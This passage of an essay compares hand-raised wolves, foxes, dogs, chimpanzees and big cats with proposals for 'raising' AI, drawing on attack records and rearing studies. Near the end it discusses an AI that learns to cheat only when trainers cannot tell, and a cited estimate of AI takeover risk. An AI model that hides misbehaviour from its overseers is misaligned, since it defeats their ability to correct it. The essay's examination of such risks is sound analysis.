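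*Adult, intensively socialized wolves show features of attachment behaviour to their handler* (Lenkei, Újváry and colleagues, 2020) reports signs of attachment in grown wolves as well, mostly towards handlers who had not raised them. Even Gácsi and her co-authors accept that intensively hand-raised wolves form a friendly bond with their carers, though they deny that it amounts to the kind of attachment dogs have. Domestication may therefore have strengthened the bond, but it probably didn't create it. There is better evidence that dogs are less afraid than wolves of people they don't know.

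These experiments can't show whether a bond restrains a wolf. The Swedish team had planned to count growls, but growling was too rare to analyse. The animals were also under six months old, and nobody threatened them or got in their way.

### The death at Kolmården

In June 2012, wolves killed Karolina Bordin, a 30-year-old keeper at Kolmården, a wildlife park in eastern Sweden. The park had socialised its wolves to people, and keepers went into the enclosure with them. Bordin was feeding a pack of eight grown males. The Local's *Former Swedish zoo head convicted over fatal wolf attack* (2016) reports that she was alone and had no alarm or radio. A year after the attack, police were still far from knowing how it happened, according to Radio Canada International's *Inquiry continues into deadly 2012 wolf attack at Swedish wildlife park* (2013).

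The park's management said at first that the wolves had attacked without warning. But The Local's *Wolves were aggressive prior to fatal attack* (2012) describes a keeper's 2011 report of an encounter with the same wolves. They had surrounded the keeper, who was also alone, and become increasingly threatening. Screaming and sudden movements seemed to excite them further, and a blow with a shovel had no effect, but the keeper escaped.

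In December 2016 the Norrköping District Court convicted Mats Höggren, who had been responsible for safety at the enclosure, of causing Bordin's death by breaching workplace safety law. It also fined the company that ran the park. Fox News reports that the court found fault with the keepers' training and written instructions, the practice of working alone, and the lack of any way to call for help. The court also said the park had not properly investigated several earlier incidents.

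All these failings were in how people worked around the wolves. Keepers would want a radio and a colleague within reach when working with unsocialised wolves, and the court evidently thought they needed both with these wolves too. The number of wolves also mattered. Each of the eight may have been relaxed with a familiar keeper on most days, but once one or two wolves attack, the rest of the pack can join in. West Mathewson may have died in a similar way, if the trouble began between his two lionesses.

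### Breeding foxes for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to domesticate the silver fox, a dark form of the red fox, at a research institute in Novosibirsk, Siberia. He thought early people had domesticated animals mainly by breeding the tamest ones. Lyudmila Trut, who joined him as a student, ran the experiment from day to day and continued it after he died in 1985. Most of what follows comes from Trut (1999), *Early Canid Domestication*.

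Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. These foxes were already tamer than wild ones, but few were friendly. Trut's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* (2017) describes how she tested them in the early years. Wearing gloves two inches thick, she opened each cage and put a stick inside. Most foxes attacked or cowered at the back, but a few just watched her, and she bred from those.

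The later tests were more detailed. From the age of one month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand and tried to stroke it. The pup took the test once in a cage and once in an enclosure with other pups, where it could choose between their company and the experimenter's. The team repeated this every month until the pup was six or seven months old, and soon afterwards put it into a class:

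- Class III foxes fled or bit when someone stroked or handled them.
- Class II foxes put up with handling but showed no friendliness.
- Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined at people.
- Class IE, the "domesticated elite", whimpered for attention and sniffed and licked people as dogs do. The team added this class in the sixth generation because some pups had outgrown the scale.

By the 1990s the team typically let no more than 4 or 5 per cent of male foxes and about 20 per cent of females breed. It sold the pelts of the foxes it removed from the herd.

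The team didn't train the pups and gave most of them only brief, timed contact with people, because it wanted their tameness to come from breeding rather than upbringing. The pups lived with their mothers until six to eight weeks of age, then with their littermates, and from three months each had its own cage. A typical elite fox therefore received far less affection than Travis or Lucy got in an ordinary week.

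The foxes bred once a year, and the share in the elite class rose as follows.

| Generation | Share of foxes in the elite class |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 30 to 35 (1999) | 70–80% |
| 58 (2017) | about 70% |

A simple rule from animal breeding explains why the change built up. Early in the experiment, Trut's team estimated that genes accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in how defensively the foxes reacted to people. Breeders predict the next generation's gain by multiplying this share by how far the chosen parents exceed the average. If the parents score 10 points above average for tameness, their pups should score about 3.5 points above it (0.35 × 10), assuming that parents pass on all of the genetic part. The next round of selection then starts from that higher average. The remaining 65 per cent came from other influences, which can include upbringing.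 These can change one fox a great deal, but its pups don't inherit the change, so carers have to start again with every litter.

### Swapping embryos between tame and aggressive foxes

Fur farmers usually got rid of very aggressive foxes. In 1970 the Novosibirsk institute began a second strain to preserve that behaviour for research, as Johnson, Wittgenstein and colleagues (2015) explain in *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure*. The breeders chose parents by how close a person could get before the fox became hostile, and by how fierce it then was. Trut compared the result to Cerberus, the guard dog of the underworld in Greek myth.

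The two strains allowed a much cleaner test of rearing against inheritance than the Kelloggs' study of one chimpanzee and one child. A tame mother might teach her pups to be calm around people, or the hormones in her womb might make them so. To separate these influences from genes, Trut took pairs of females, one tame and one aggressive, that were each about a week pregnant. A fox's uterus has two branches, or horns. Trut replaced the embryos in one horn of the recipient with embryos from the other female, the donor, so that the recipient carried some of her own pups and some of the donor's. The donor was the tame female in some transplants and the aggressive one in others. Coat colour is inherited, so Trut could tell the pups apart when they were born seven weeks later.

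The pups behaved like their genetic mothers. Trut remembers one aggressive female with foster pups from a tame mother. The foster pups could barely walk, but they were already rushing to the cage door and wagging their tails when a person stood nearby. The female growled at them, picked them up by the neck and threw them back into the nest. Her own pups growled at people and ran to the nest by themselves. Trut's article gives no count of the pups, but she says the team saw the same pattern repeatedly. Rearing can't easily explain it, because pups from the same womb and the same cage turned out so differently.

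Later researchers crossed the two strains, bred the offspring with one another and scored the behaviour of 536 foxes from the resulting generation. They found several regions of the fox genome that seemed to affect behaviour, so tameness probably depends on many genes.

Selection appears to have changed the tame foxes' development and hormones as well as their behavior. Ordinary fox pups start to fear unfamiliar things at about six weeks, but the tame strain started at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people. After 12 generations, their resting levels of corticosteroids, hormones that help the body deal with stress, were slightly more than half those of other farmed foxes. By generations 28 to 30, the levels had halved again. These changes would be unlikely in a fox that had merely learned to hide its fear.

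But selection mainly changed how foxes behaved towards a person who approached them, which was what the tests measured. Trut wrote in 1999 that the ancestors' aggressive behaviour had entirely disappeared, yet she also described tame pups snarling fiercely at one another as they competed for a handler's attention. Nobody had selected them for gentleness towards other foxes. So far as training an AI resembles breeding, it may also mainly change the behaviour that is tested.

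A fox called Pushinka showed another limit. In March 1974 Trut moved into a small house with her to find out what kind of bond an elite fox from the fifteenth generation would form. Pushinka was frantic at first and would not eat, but within about a week she was lying at Trut's feet while Trut worked. After giving birth, she carried a pup over and put it down in front of Trut. One evening in July she heard a stranger's footsteps outside, ran at him and barked like a guard dog. He was the night guard, and she stopped once Trut spoke to him calmly.

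Trut took this as proof of doglike loyalty. She had never before seen Pushinka behave aggressively towards a person, and it happened only after the fox had a home and someone she was attached to. Gua, and possibly Travis, had also attacked in defence of a carer. Breeding for tameness had evidently not removed this reaction, though a fox weighing a few kilograms could do little harm.

### The dispute over the foxes' origins

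The foxes in Belyaev's experiment descended from farmed foxes, although people often tell the story as if he had turned wild foxes into pets in ten generations. Belyaev never said that his founders were wild, but Trut called them wild in the title of her 2017 article. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the founders' ancestry to eastern Canada, where farmers on Prince Edward Island had been breeding foxes for fur since the late nineteenth century. In 1928 a Canadian promoter supplied 65 pairs to start fur farming in Russia. In a sample of 24 foxes from the experiment, all the DNA that passes down through mothers came from Canadian foxes.

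Some of the Canadian foxes were already unusually friendly. A photograph from 1922 shows a farm owner holding one in his arms. Lord and colleagues found no record that farmers deliberately bred for friendliness, but people in the trade knew that calm foxes reproduced better. Belyaev was therefore selecting among differences already present in the herd, which is also how Johnson and colleagues explain why the foxes changed so quickly at first.

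The same researchers also questioned a claim about the foxes' looks. Some of the tame foxes had white patches, curled tails or floppy ears, and Belyaev believed that selection for tameness alone had produced these features. Biologists use the term domestication syndrome for a set of such traits that domesticated animals supposedly share. But white patches and floppy ears had already appeared on the Canadian farms, where breeders had selected for unusual coats. In Novosibirsk, 12 per cent of the tame strain had white patches, compared with 1 per cent of unselected foxes. Floppy ears were rare in both groups, at 0.23 per cent of the tame strain and 0.17 per cent of unselected foxes.

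Even the difference in white patches could be due to chance. In a small population, a trait can become common because a few of the chosen parents happen to carry it. Trut argued in 1999 that inbreeding couldn't explain the new traits because the team had taken care to keep it low, but low inbreeding doesn't rule out this kind of chance. Belyaev's case would be stronger if the tamest foxes were also the most likely to have the traits, and Lord and colleagues found no data showing this.

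Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepted some of the points about the foxes' history but replied that the critics' criteria were too strict and left out features that most domesticated animals share. Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, also objected to the critics' evaluation. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered for the critics in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that many of the supposed shared features rest on bad comparisons. One study, for example, had compared the brains of domestic horses with those of Przewalski's horses, which turn out to descend from domestic horses. In their view, increased tameness is the only trait that all domesticated animals clearly share, because tameness is part of what people mean by "domesticated".

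The critics are more convincing about floppy ears and white patches, since those traits came before the selection that was supposed to have caused them. Curled tails support Belyaev better, because the first descriptions of them come from the tame strain. But foxes also raise their tails when excited, so the curl may only show how a tame fox feels around people. The critics don't dispute the change in temperament. They call the experiment a powerful study of the genetics of behaviour and accept that the tame foxes carry inherited differences in social development.

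The foxes' history does affect how quickly we should expect breeding to work. Ten generations were enough for nearly a fifth of the pups to seek out people as dogs do, but those generations followed decades of life on farms. When Trut's group tried to domesticate river otters caught in the wild, only 8 of 50 contributed to the next generation, and Lord and colleagues report that the project ended. Large, slow-breeding animals would take far longer. A female chimpanzee usually first gives birth at about thirteen, so ten generations would take about 130 years, and the breeders would have to keep most of the animals from reproducing.

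### Dogs

Dogs are the most successful result of this kind of change. Their domestication began between 40,000 and 15,000 years ago, and people have since bred them for herding, hunting, guarding and company. Many dogs show secure attachment to their owners in the Strange Situation Test, according to the review *The Indispensable Dog*. Hundreds of millions of dogs live among people, and most never seriously hurt anyone.

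Dogs still need a good upbringing. A puppy begins to fear unfamiliar things at 8 to 12 weeks, depending on the breed, and one that has hardly met people by then may be afraid of them for life. Trut thought her foxes, too, would become fully doglike only through close contact with people. Breeding made that contact much more effective.

Breeding can also make dogs more dangerous. People have bred some to threaten strangers or to fight, and the aggressive foxes came from the same kind of farm stock as the tame ones. Lord and colleagues mention a study in which breeders who started with nervous dogs changed their line's behaviour within three generations.

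Even an affectionate family dog may bite when it is in pain, guarding food or startled from sleep. Most bites are minor, but large dogs kill people every year, sometimes members of their own household. So besides relying on a dog's ancestry and affection, owners train it, put it on a lead in the street and, if they are careful, stay in the room when it is with a small child.

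## What the animal cases share, and how common attacks are

Most of the animals in the main cases hurt someone. But people mostly write about the ones that attack, so we can't judge from these cases how dangerous hand-raised animals usually are. The cases are more useful for showing how attacks happen.

### The cases compared

| Animal | Age when taken | Bond with carer | When trouble began | Trigger | Person hurt | What happened to the animal |
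|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gua | 7½ months | Strong, mainly with Winthrop | 15 months | Quarrels between carers | Carer, not badly | Left the home at 16½ months |
| Lucy | 2 days | Strong and lasting | By age 10 | Growing strength, maturity | No severe attack known | Released in Gambia, died at about 23 |
| Nim | 2 weeks | Strong, but often broken off | Before age 1 | Often slight or unknown | Carers and teachers | Went to a laboratory, then a ranch |
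| Moe | Infancy | Raised as a son | First reported bite at about 32 | Unknown | A police officer, then a woman | Went to a sanctuary |
| Travis | Infancy | Strong | 13 (earlier bites alleged) | Agitated and loose, possibly drugged | Owner's friend | Police shot him |
| Buck | Infancy | Owner called him her son | About 17 | Unknown | Owner's daughter | A deputy shot him |
| Mantacore | Birth | Close, perhaps weaker later | Almost 7 | Awkward turn, struggle or fall | Carer | Lived to 17 |
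| Mathewson's lionesses | Cubs | Close, with daily walks | 2017, age unknown | Possibly a fight between them | A worker, then the carer | Moved elsewhere |
| Easley's tiger | Unclear | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown | Carer | Moved elsewhere |
| Christian | Cub | Strong | None recorded | None | Nobody | Released in Kenya |

In the cases with good records of early life, the animal became attached to someone. Lucy and Christian sought out the people who had looked after them even after they no longer relied on those people for food or protection.

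Animals could do more damage as they grew up, but it is less clear that they became more likely to bite. Gua and Nim both bit carers as infants. Maturity may also add new motives for attacking. Janis Carter, for example, saw Dash's attack on her as a bid for rank. Most owners part with their chimpanzees by adulthood, so there are few records of adults living freely in a home.

A bond with one person did not extend to others. Moe, Travis and Buck hurt people other than the owners who raised them, and so did Mathewson's lionesses the first time they killed. A larger set of incidents offers some support for this. Garner (2018), in *Big Cat Safety Issues in the United States*, combined the records of four campaigning organisations and found 359 incidents involving captive big cats between 2000 and 2018. In private settings with no business purpose, owners made up 17 per cent of the people injured,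 while adults and children who had no part in the cats' care made up 74 per cent. Owners may have been injured less often because of the bond or because they were better at handling the cats, or they may not have reported their injuries. But across all settings, 10 of the 15 people killed were owners or zookeepers.

Years of good behaviour told carers little about how an animal would act in rare situations, as in Travis's case. Even if the danger were constant, a clean record could rule out only a fairly high risk. After n years without an attack, we can be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk is below roughly 3/n. For 17 years, the exact limit is about 16 per cent a year, which is far too high for an animal that can maim someone.

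### How affection led carers to discount warnings

Carers who loved an animal tended to trust what they knew of it over warnings about its species, as Sandra Herold did with Travis. They also tended to find kind explanations when something went wrong. Roy Horn believed Mantacore had been rescuing him, and Ryan Easley's father called the fatal bite a love bite. West Mathewson still described his lionesses as friendly after they had killed a worker. Any one of these explanations could be right, but a carer who explains every incident this way will never count one against the animal.

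Taking a warning seriously could also mean losing the animal. Herold had lost her daughter and husband, and the animal-control officer was telling her she couldn't keep Travis either. Lincoln Park Zoo's *Primates as Pets* (2024) says owners are reluctant to report injuries in case officials confiscate or kill the animal. Animal Welfare Institute's *Incidents Involving Primates Kept as Pets* describes a Kentucky babysitter whose marmoset, a small monkey, bit a child in 2023. The babysitter reportedly persuaded the child to tell her guardians that the animal had died, and nobody reported the bite for at least two weeks.

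The most worried owners probably give their animals up early. If so, the people who still have a grown chimpanzee at home tend to be more optimistic than owners in general, and their confidence is poor evidence that keeping one is safe.

Affection doesn't always make people underestimate an animal. The Temerlins adored Lucy but still put bars in their house. Knowing an animal well can also make people safer, as when Chris Byrne learned to coax Nim back to his cage by welcoming him calmly. And people can underestimate an animal they don't love. Nyhus, Tilson and Tomlinson (2003), in *Dangerous animals in captivity*, found that 42 per cent of the people hurt or killed by captive tigers were visitors and almost a quarter were under 20. They concluded that victims had underestimated the danger. The figures don't measure what victims believed, but the conclusion is plausible, because a visitor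 who sees a calm tiger beside a confident owner may feel confident too.

### How often captive big cats attack

The base rate is how often an outcome occurs among all comparable cases, including those that never made the news. To work it out for big cats, we need the number of attacks and the number of animals that could have attacked, and both are uncertain.

Nyhus and his co-authors searched 30 international media sources and other documents for attacks by captive tigers between 1998 and 2001. They found 59 incidents worldwide. In the United States, tigers killed seven people and injured at least 27, or 1.75 deaths and about seven injuries a year, though the paper lists at least nine injuries a year. All but one of the fatal American attacks involved privately owned tigers or private facilities.

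Later counts show fewer deaths per year. Garner counted 15 deaths from all big cats over 18 years, or 0.83 a year. Big Cat Rescue, a campaigning sanctuary, has logged 163 deaths worldwide since 1990, including 26 in the United States, or about 0.7 a year there. Tigers may have killed unusually many people in the four years Nyhus's team studied, or more tigers may have been privately owned then.

No government agency tracks these attacks, so all the counts depend heavily on news reports. They probably include most deaths but miss many injuries. They can also mistake wild animals for escaped pets. Garner judged that 25 of the supposed escaped pets on the list were more likely wild animals, mostly cougars spreading back into the Midwest.

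The number of cats is even less certain. The House committee estimated that 20,000 were in private hands, but Undark's *Are 20,000 Big Cats Caged in the U.S.?* (2024) reports that owners had registered only about 100 under the Big Cat Public Safety Act. Some owners must have ignored the law, and licensed exhibitors are a separate group. Garner's *A Census of Federally Regulated Big Cat Populations within the United States* (2021) counted 4,103 big cats, including 1,538 tigers, at exhibitors and other federally regulated facilities. It left out private pets and some large sanctuaries. The PETA Foundation, which supported the law, estimated that there were about 3,200 captive big cats in total, so 20,000 is almost certainly far too high.

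Britain has no central record either, so Draper, Lewis and colleagues (2024) compiled their own for *Private Keeping of Dangerous Wild Animals in Great Britain*. They found 3,950 licensed animals across all dangerous species in 2020.

Dogs are a useful comparison because their numbers are better known. The CDC's *QuickStats* (2023) reports 468 U.S. deaths caused by dogs between 2011 and 2021, an average of 43 a year. The United States has about 83 million dogs. The table below divides the number of animals by the number of people they kill each year, using a low and a high estimate for big cats.

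| Animals in the United States | Deaths a year | Assumed number of animals | Yearly risk that one animal kills someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigers, low estimate | 1.75 | 1,500 | 1 in 860 |
| Tigers, high estimate | 1.75 | 15,000 | 1 in 8,600 |
| All big cats, low estimate | 0.83 | 4,100 | 1 in 4,900 |
| All big cats, high estimate | 0.83 | 20,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| Dogs | 43 | 83 million | 1 in 1.9 million |

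Dogs kill far more people in total, but a captive big cat is somewhere between 80 and 2,300 times as likely as a dog to kill someone in a given year. This estimate combines figures from different years. It also understates how much more dangerous it is to live with a tiger than with a dog, because most dogs share a house with people while most big cats live behind a fence. The risk per hour of close contact would be a better measure, but nobody has recorded the hours.

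Even counts of deaths from dogs vary by source. For 2021, the CDC gives 81, while the National Canine Research Council's *Report on Dog Bite Related Fatalities That Occurred in 2021* (2023) gives 51. The CDC uses the recorded cause of each death and includes people whom a dog struck without biting. The council investigates each case itself. Using the council's lower figure would make big cats look even more dangerous by comparison.

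Campaigners on both sides have published misleading or unexplained odds. *Total Numbers and Odds of an Accidental Death in the USA*, from REXANO, a group that supports exotic-animal owners, put the yearly odds of death from a captive bear at 1 in 2.4 billion. It divided the deaths by the whole American population, nearly all of whom never go near a captive bear. *Stopping Private Ownership of Captive Big Cats* (2016), from the animal-welfare charity IFAW, said tigers were 360 to 720 times as likely as dogs to be involved in fatal attacks. It did not explain how it calculated that figure, though the figure falls within the range above.

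### How a small yearly risk adds up

Garner's list includes about 184 incidents in which a big cat injured or killed someone, or roughly ten a year. Dividing these among the 4,103 cats in the census gives a yearly risk, r, of about 0.25 per cent for each cat. If that risk stays the same and each year is independent of the last, the chance that a cat injures or kills no one in n years is (1 − r)^n, and the chance of at least one injury or death is 1 − (1 − r)^n.

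A captive big cat can live for 20 years. The chance that it hurts someone in that time is 1 − 0.9975^20, or about 5 per cent. So about 19 out of 20 people who each kept one cat for its whole life could truthfully say that it had never hurt anyone. For someone who kept ten cats for 20 years, or 200 cat-years, the chance would rise to about 39 per cent.

The 0.25 per cent figure is probably too low for cats like Mantacore, because the census includes many zoo animals that keepers never touch. If regular contact made the risk ten times higher, the owner of one cat would have a 40 per cent chance of an injury or death over 20 years, so most such owners would still see no attack.

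The risk isn't constant, since a cub can do little harm and an adult's risk depends on where it lives and who goes near it. The calculation is still useful because it shows that many animals could live their whole lives without attacking anyone, even at a level of risk that few people would accept.

### How often pet chimpanzees attack

A base rate for pet chimpanzees is harder to find because most lists combine them with monkeys and lemurs. The Animal Welfare Institute, an advocacy group, counts more than 300 dangerous incidents with pet primates since 1990, with 153 adults and 78 children injured. PETA's *Primate Incidents in the United States* (2021), which also covers captive primates that aren't pets, lists more than 310 injuries but only one human death.

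Deaths are therefore a poor measure of the danger. Charla Nash and St. James Davis both survived, so a count of deaths would leave them out and make a pet chimpanzee look safer than a dog.

Injury counts probably miss most bites. Lincoln Park Zoo cites a tally of 133 attacks by pet primates between 2000 and 2020, and says the United States has at least 15,000 such pets. Together these figures suggest that about 1 pet primate in 2,300 attacks someone in a given year. But the zoo also cites a 2010 study in which half the pet primates had bitten someone. Many of those bites were no doubt minor, and the animals in the study may not be typical, but the difference is too large for the tally to be close to complete.

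The number of chimpanzees kept as pets was always small. April Truitt, the sanctuary director who says she warned Herold, knew of about 235 privately owned chimpanzees in 2009. *Project ChimpCARE*, a national survey, found more than 250, of which 129 were pets or belonged to breeders for the pet trade.

With so few animals, even rare attacks would mean a considerable risk from each one. As an illustration, if 130 pet chimpanzees together mauled one person every five years, each would have a 1 in 650 chance of mauling someone in a given year. But many of those chimpanzees would be infants or live in cages. If all the maulings came from 20 adults that had the run of a house, as Travis often did, the yearly chance for each adult would be 1 in 100. Nobody knows how many such adults there are, so we can't say whether Travis was a rare exception or fairly typical of a very small group.

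### Whether the upbringing itself did damage

Some of these animals might have been dangerous partly because people raised them. Herold and the Temerlins took their chimpanzees from mothers who would have taught them how to live with other chimpanzees. If the separation made them more aggressive, these cases would be evidence that a bad upbringing does harm, and weaker evidence of what a good one can do.

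*The impact of atypical early histories on pet or performer chimpanzees* (Freeman and Ross, 2014) studied 60 chimpanzees at six zoos and three sanctuaries, 36 of them former pets or performers. The researchers used old records to estimate how much of its first four years each chimpanzee had spent with humans and with other chimpanzees. They compared three groups: six raised mostly by humans, 32 with a mixed upbringing and 21 raised mostly among chimpanzees. Observers watched the animals for 1,385 hours in all.

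| Share of time spent | Mostly humans | Mixed | Mostly chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming others | 2.4% | 3.2% | 8.6% |
| Being groomed | 1.5% | 3.1% | 6.5% |
| Sexual behaviour with others | 0% | 0.14% | 0.54% |

Chimpanzees groom one another to make and keep social ties, so the human-raised ones seem to have missed something important. *Early life experience and alterations of group composition*, a later study of former pets and performers, suggests that they groom less because people don't usually groom chimpanzees, so the infants get little practice. In that study too, chimpanzees that had lived mainly with other chimpanzees in infancy spent more time grooming others than those that had not.

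Freeman and Ross found no difference in aggression between the groups. This is weak evidence that the groups were equally aggressive, because the observers saw almost no fighting in any group and only six chimpanzees had been raised mostly by humans. The team also didn't measure aggression towards people, which matters most for the cases here.

Other studies suggest that an unusual early life has lasting effects. In *Atypical early life histories predict lower extraversion* (2016), carers rated the personalities of 88 chimpanzees, and those that had spent less of their infancy with other chimpanzees scored lower for extraversion. *Atypical experiences of captive chimpanzees* (Jacobson, Freeman and colleagues, 2017) measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the hair of 60 adult chimpanzees and found more in those that had spent more of their lives around humans.

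Isolation from other chimpanzees may do more harm than human company does. Chen, Pipolo and colleagues (2024), in *The Lasting Impact of Social Isolation*, watched ten chimpanzees, all former pets and entertainers, for 116 hours at a Spanish sanctuary and recorded abnormal behaviour such as poking themselves or grooming too much. Three that had lived without other chimpanzees and reached the sanctuary as adults accounted for 81 per cent of it. Among those that had lived with other chimpanzees before their rescue, animals rescued later did not show more abnormal behaviour than those rescued earlier. Ten animals are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern fits Lucy and Travis, who had affectionate human homes and no chimpanzee company.

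The most relevant evidence on aggression towards people comes from the Yerkes primate centre, where staff raised infant chimpanzees in two kinds of nursery in the early 1990s. In the standard nursery, the infants grew up mainly with one another and people gave them basic care. According to Andrea Clay's doctoral thesis, *Attachment and early rearing*, carers in the other nursery spent an extra four hours a day with the infants, five days a week, and tried to behave as chimpanzee mothers do. In *Enhancement of attachment and cognitive development of young nursery-reared chimpanzees*, van Ijzendoorn, Bard and colleagues (2009) studied 29 infants from the standard nursery and 17 that received the extra care. As their title suggests, the extra care appeared to help the infants.

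In *Effects of sex and early rearing condition on adult behavior*, Clay, Bard and Bloomsmith (2018) assessed chimpanzees from both nurseries about 20 years later, along with others raised by their mothers. Males that had received the extra human care were more aggressive towards people than males from either other group. Chimpanzees from the extra-care nursery were also rated lower for well-being than those raised by their mothers.

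This result counts against the idea that warm care in infancy makes adult chimpanzees gentle with people. But the difference could be due to chance, because there must have been few males and the researchers tested many other outcomes. The chimpanzees from the extra-care nursery also showed more neutral behaviour towards people, so the males may have been more aggressive partly because they took more interest in people. The carers gave the extra attention only in infancy and during working hours, which is very different from thirteen years in the Herolds' house.

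Human rearing therefore seems to have harmed chimpanzees' social lives, and it may have made some males more aggressive towards people. It can't fully explain the attacks, though. Carter raised Dash, but Goblin, a wild chimpanzee who wasn't raised by people, also shoved and jumped on a person he knew.

### What the carers owed the animals

Another reading is that these relationships failed because people withdrew from them. The Kelloggs stopped raising Gua after nine months. Terrace moved Nim away from his first family, let his teachers come and go, and sent him back to an institute that sold him to a laboratory. The Temerlins took Lucy to Gambia and left her there after a few weeks. On this reading, the cases aren't evidence that love doesn't work.

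This explains well what went wrong for Lucy and Nim, and some of the people involved came to agree, but it explains the attacks on people less well. Nim was biting before he lost his first family. Tamara Brogoitti and Herold each kept a chimpanzee until the day police shot it. Horn was still working with his cats, and Mathewson was still walking with his, when the animals attacked.

A committed owner can still fail to provide what an animal needs. Herold never abandoned Travis, but he lived without other chimpanzees and had no enclosure that reliably held him. Lincoln Park Zoo says chimpanzees need to live in mixed groups, and cites an estimate that keeping one properly costs $25,000 a year. A chimpanzee can live for decades, so a carer also needs a plan for who will look after it if they die first. Herold acknowledged this problem in the letter she never posted.

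The carers had a special duty to provide these things because they, or the people they bought from, had created the need. Taking an infant from its mother and raising it as a human makes it dependent on people and may make it hard for the animal to live with its own kind. The carers also had a duty to protect neighbours and visitors, who hadn't chosen to live with the animal. A strong enclosure shared with other chimpanzees would have partly met both duties, though the carers would have had to stop treating the animal as a child of the family.

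Truitt said in 2009 that the owners of about 70 chimpanzees would give them up if they could find a good home. Even animals in a sanctuary can lose their home. National Geographic's *What do we owe former lab chimps?* describes the closure of a California sanctuary with more than 480 animals, including 42 chimpanzees. Most of the chimpanzees had come from laboratories, and a few from film work or overwhelmed owners. A year later, 18 of the chimpanzees still had no permanent home.

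## The argument from raised animals to AI

The Temerlins raised Lucy by feeding, dressing and comforting her. Nobody can do that for a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. People who want to raise an AI therefore have to explain what raising it would involve and who its parent would be.

### Proposals for raising an AI

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. In a shorter second stage, they train it to hold a conversation and behave well. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) compare the second stage to "putting lipstick on a pig", because by then the model has acquired most of its skills and ways of reasoning, and users can easily get round the good behaviour added later.

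They would rewrite the pretraining text so that the model learned values along with everything else. A single narrator, "I", would experience all of it, so *Moby Dick* would become a book that the narrator is reading today. The narrator would learn facts in the course of its life, for example from a kind grandfather who explains forestry and talks about looking after the land. It would also take part in conversations as a student, friend or relative. The material would progress from simple definitions of honesty to hard dilemmas in medicine and journalism, expressing the same values from the start.

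In this plan, an existing language model plays the parent instead of a human. It would do the rewriting, including the grandfather's lines, and pass on its own values. Such a model seems an odd choice of teacher because its good behaviour is only superficial. Aydin and colleagues answer that it behaves well as long as nobody is trying to manipulate it, and they expect the same values to go deeper in the student. They report no experiment and accept that the method may only add another layer of protection to existing ones. Tying knowledge to values may also work less well than they hope, since a person can remember a kind teacher fondly and still misuse what he taught.

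In *An Excerpt from Raising AI*, from his 2025 book, the computer scientist De Kai treats everyone as a parent to AI. By AI he means the systems that choose what people see on social media as well as chatbots. These systems imitate and amplify their users' behaviour, so he wants each user to act as a guardian and role model.

The review *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations* endorses the comparison with parenting but argues that De Kai identifies the wrong people as the parents. It defines a parent as someone who controls a child's early surroundings, since children copy their classmates and neighbours too. On this view, the engineers who train a model are its early parents, the companies that release it take over later, and users are more like neighbours. The scientists who invent new learning algorithms are closer to evolution, because they determine what kinds of mind are possible. This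 division of roles is more convincing than De Kai's, and it means that a user who is kind to a chatbot has little of a parent's influence.

Priyanka Bharadwaj, who worked as a matchmaker in India for ten years, proposes an approach she calls relational alignment. Alignment means getting an AI's aims and behaviour to fit what people want. In *Relational Alignment* she imagines asking an AI to summarise her CV. It gets her experience wrong, she corrects it and explains that this matters to her, and a week later it makes the same mistake. She wants an AI that would treat the correction as a sign of what she values and remember it. In *Matchmaking to machine alignment* she casts humans as stewards or parents, and wants them to build AIs that track whether they have earned a person's trust and try to make amends after a mistake. She presents relational alignment as an addition to other safety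 work.

Such an AI would probably be a more considerate assistant. But Nim signed "sorry" to a woman whose cheek he had nearly torn off, and making amends only helps when people can recover from the mistake.

### Lion cubs, tiger cubs and Treadwell's bears

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, compared AI to a lion cub and a baby chimpanzee in a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, crediting the idea to a podcast about art. She said such an animal "could just tear off your face when it's an adult", however well you raise it. She worried that an AI might have motives we don't share, even if it understood the world much as we do. Lions and chimpanzees probably have much the same sense of how objects behave as we do, she thought, and an AI that learns from human language should share many of our concepts.

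Cotra also said that primatologists had raised chimpanzees at home for years until something frightened the animal and it killed the person who was like its parent. She named no case, and the well-documented ones don't match. The popular local chimpanzee she described sounds like Travis, but Sandra Herold wasn't a primatologist and Travis didn't kill anyone. Big cats fit her description better, since lionesses killed West Mathewson, who had reared them. Her warning requires only that a bond can fail, which is also true of bonds with chimpanzees.

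Elsewhere in the interview, Cotra described a more hopeful view of raising an AI, in which a model is at first weaker than its trainers, so they can catch most of its early cheating, as parents do with a small child. The model might come to value honesty and keep that value even when it could cheat unnoticed. But punishment might teach it to cheat only when nobody can tell. In either case, trainers would stop seeing it cheat. Gua's carers had a similar problem with her prompt but superficial obedience. Cotra called such analogies "leaky" and wanted experiments to settle the question.

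In spring 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told CBS that humanity was like someone with a "really cute tiger cub". Nolan's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports his view that we should worry unless we can be very sure the cub won't want to kill us when it grows up. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent, which he called a "wild guess". Hinton offered the tiger to help people understand the danger emotionally, not as evidence. His test may be too easy to pass, because a tiger can maim someone without wanting to kill him, as Mantacore may have done when he crushed Roy Horn's windpipe.

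In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) uses the example of Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who spent thirteen summers with grizzlies in an Alaskan national park. Treadwell petted the bears, talked to them and often spoke of his love for them. He refused to put an electric fence round his camp, and he gave up bear spray after using it once because of the pain he thought it had caused. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend.

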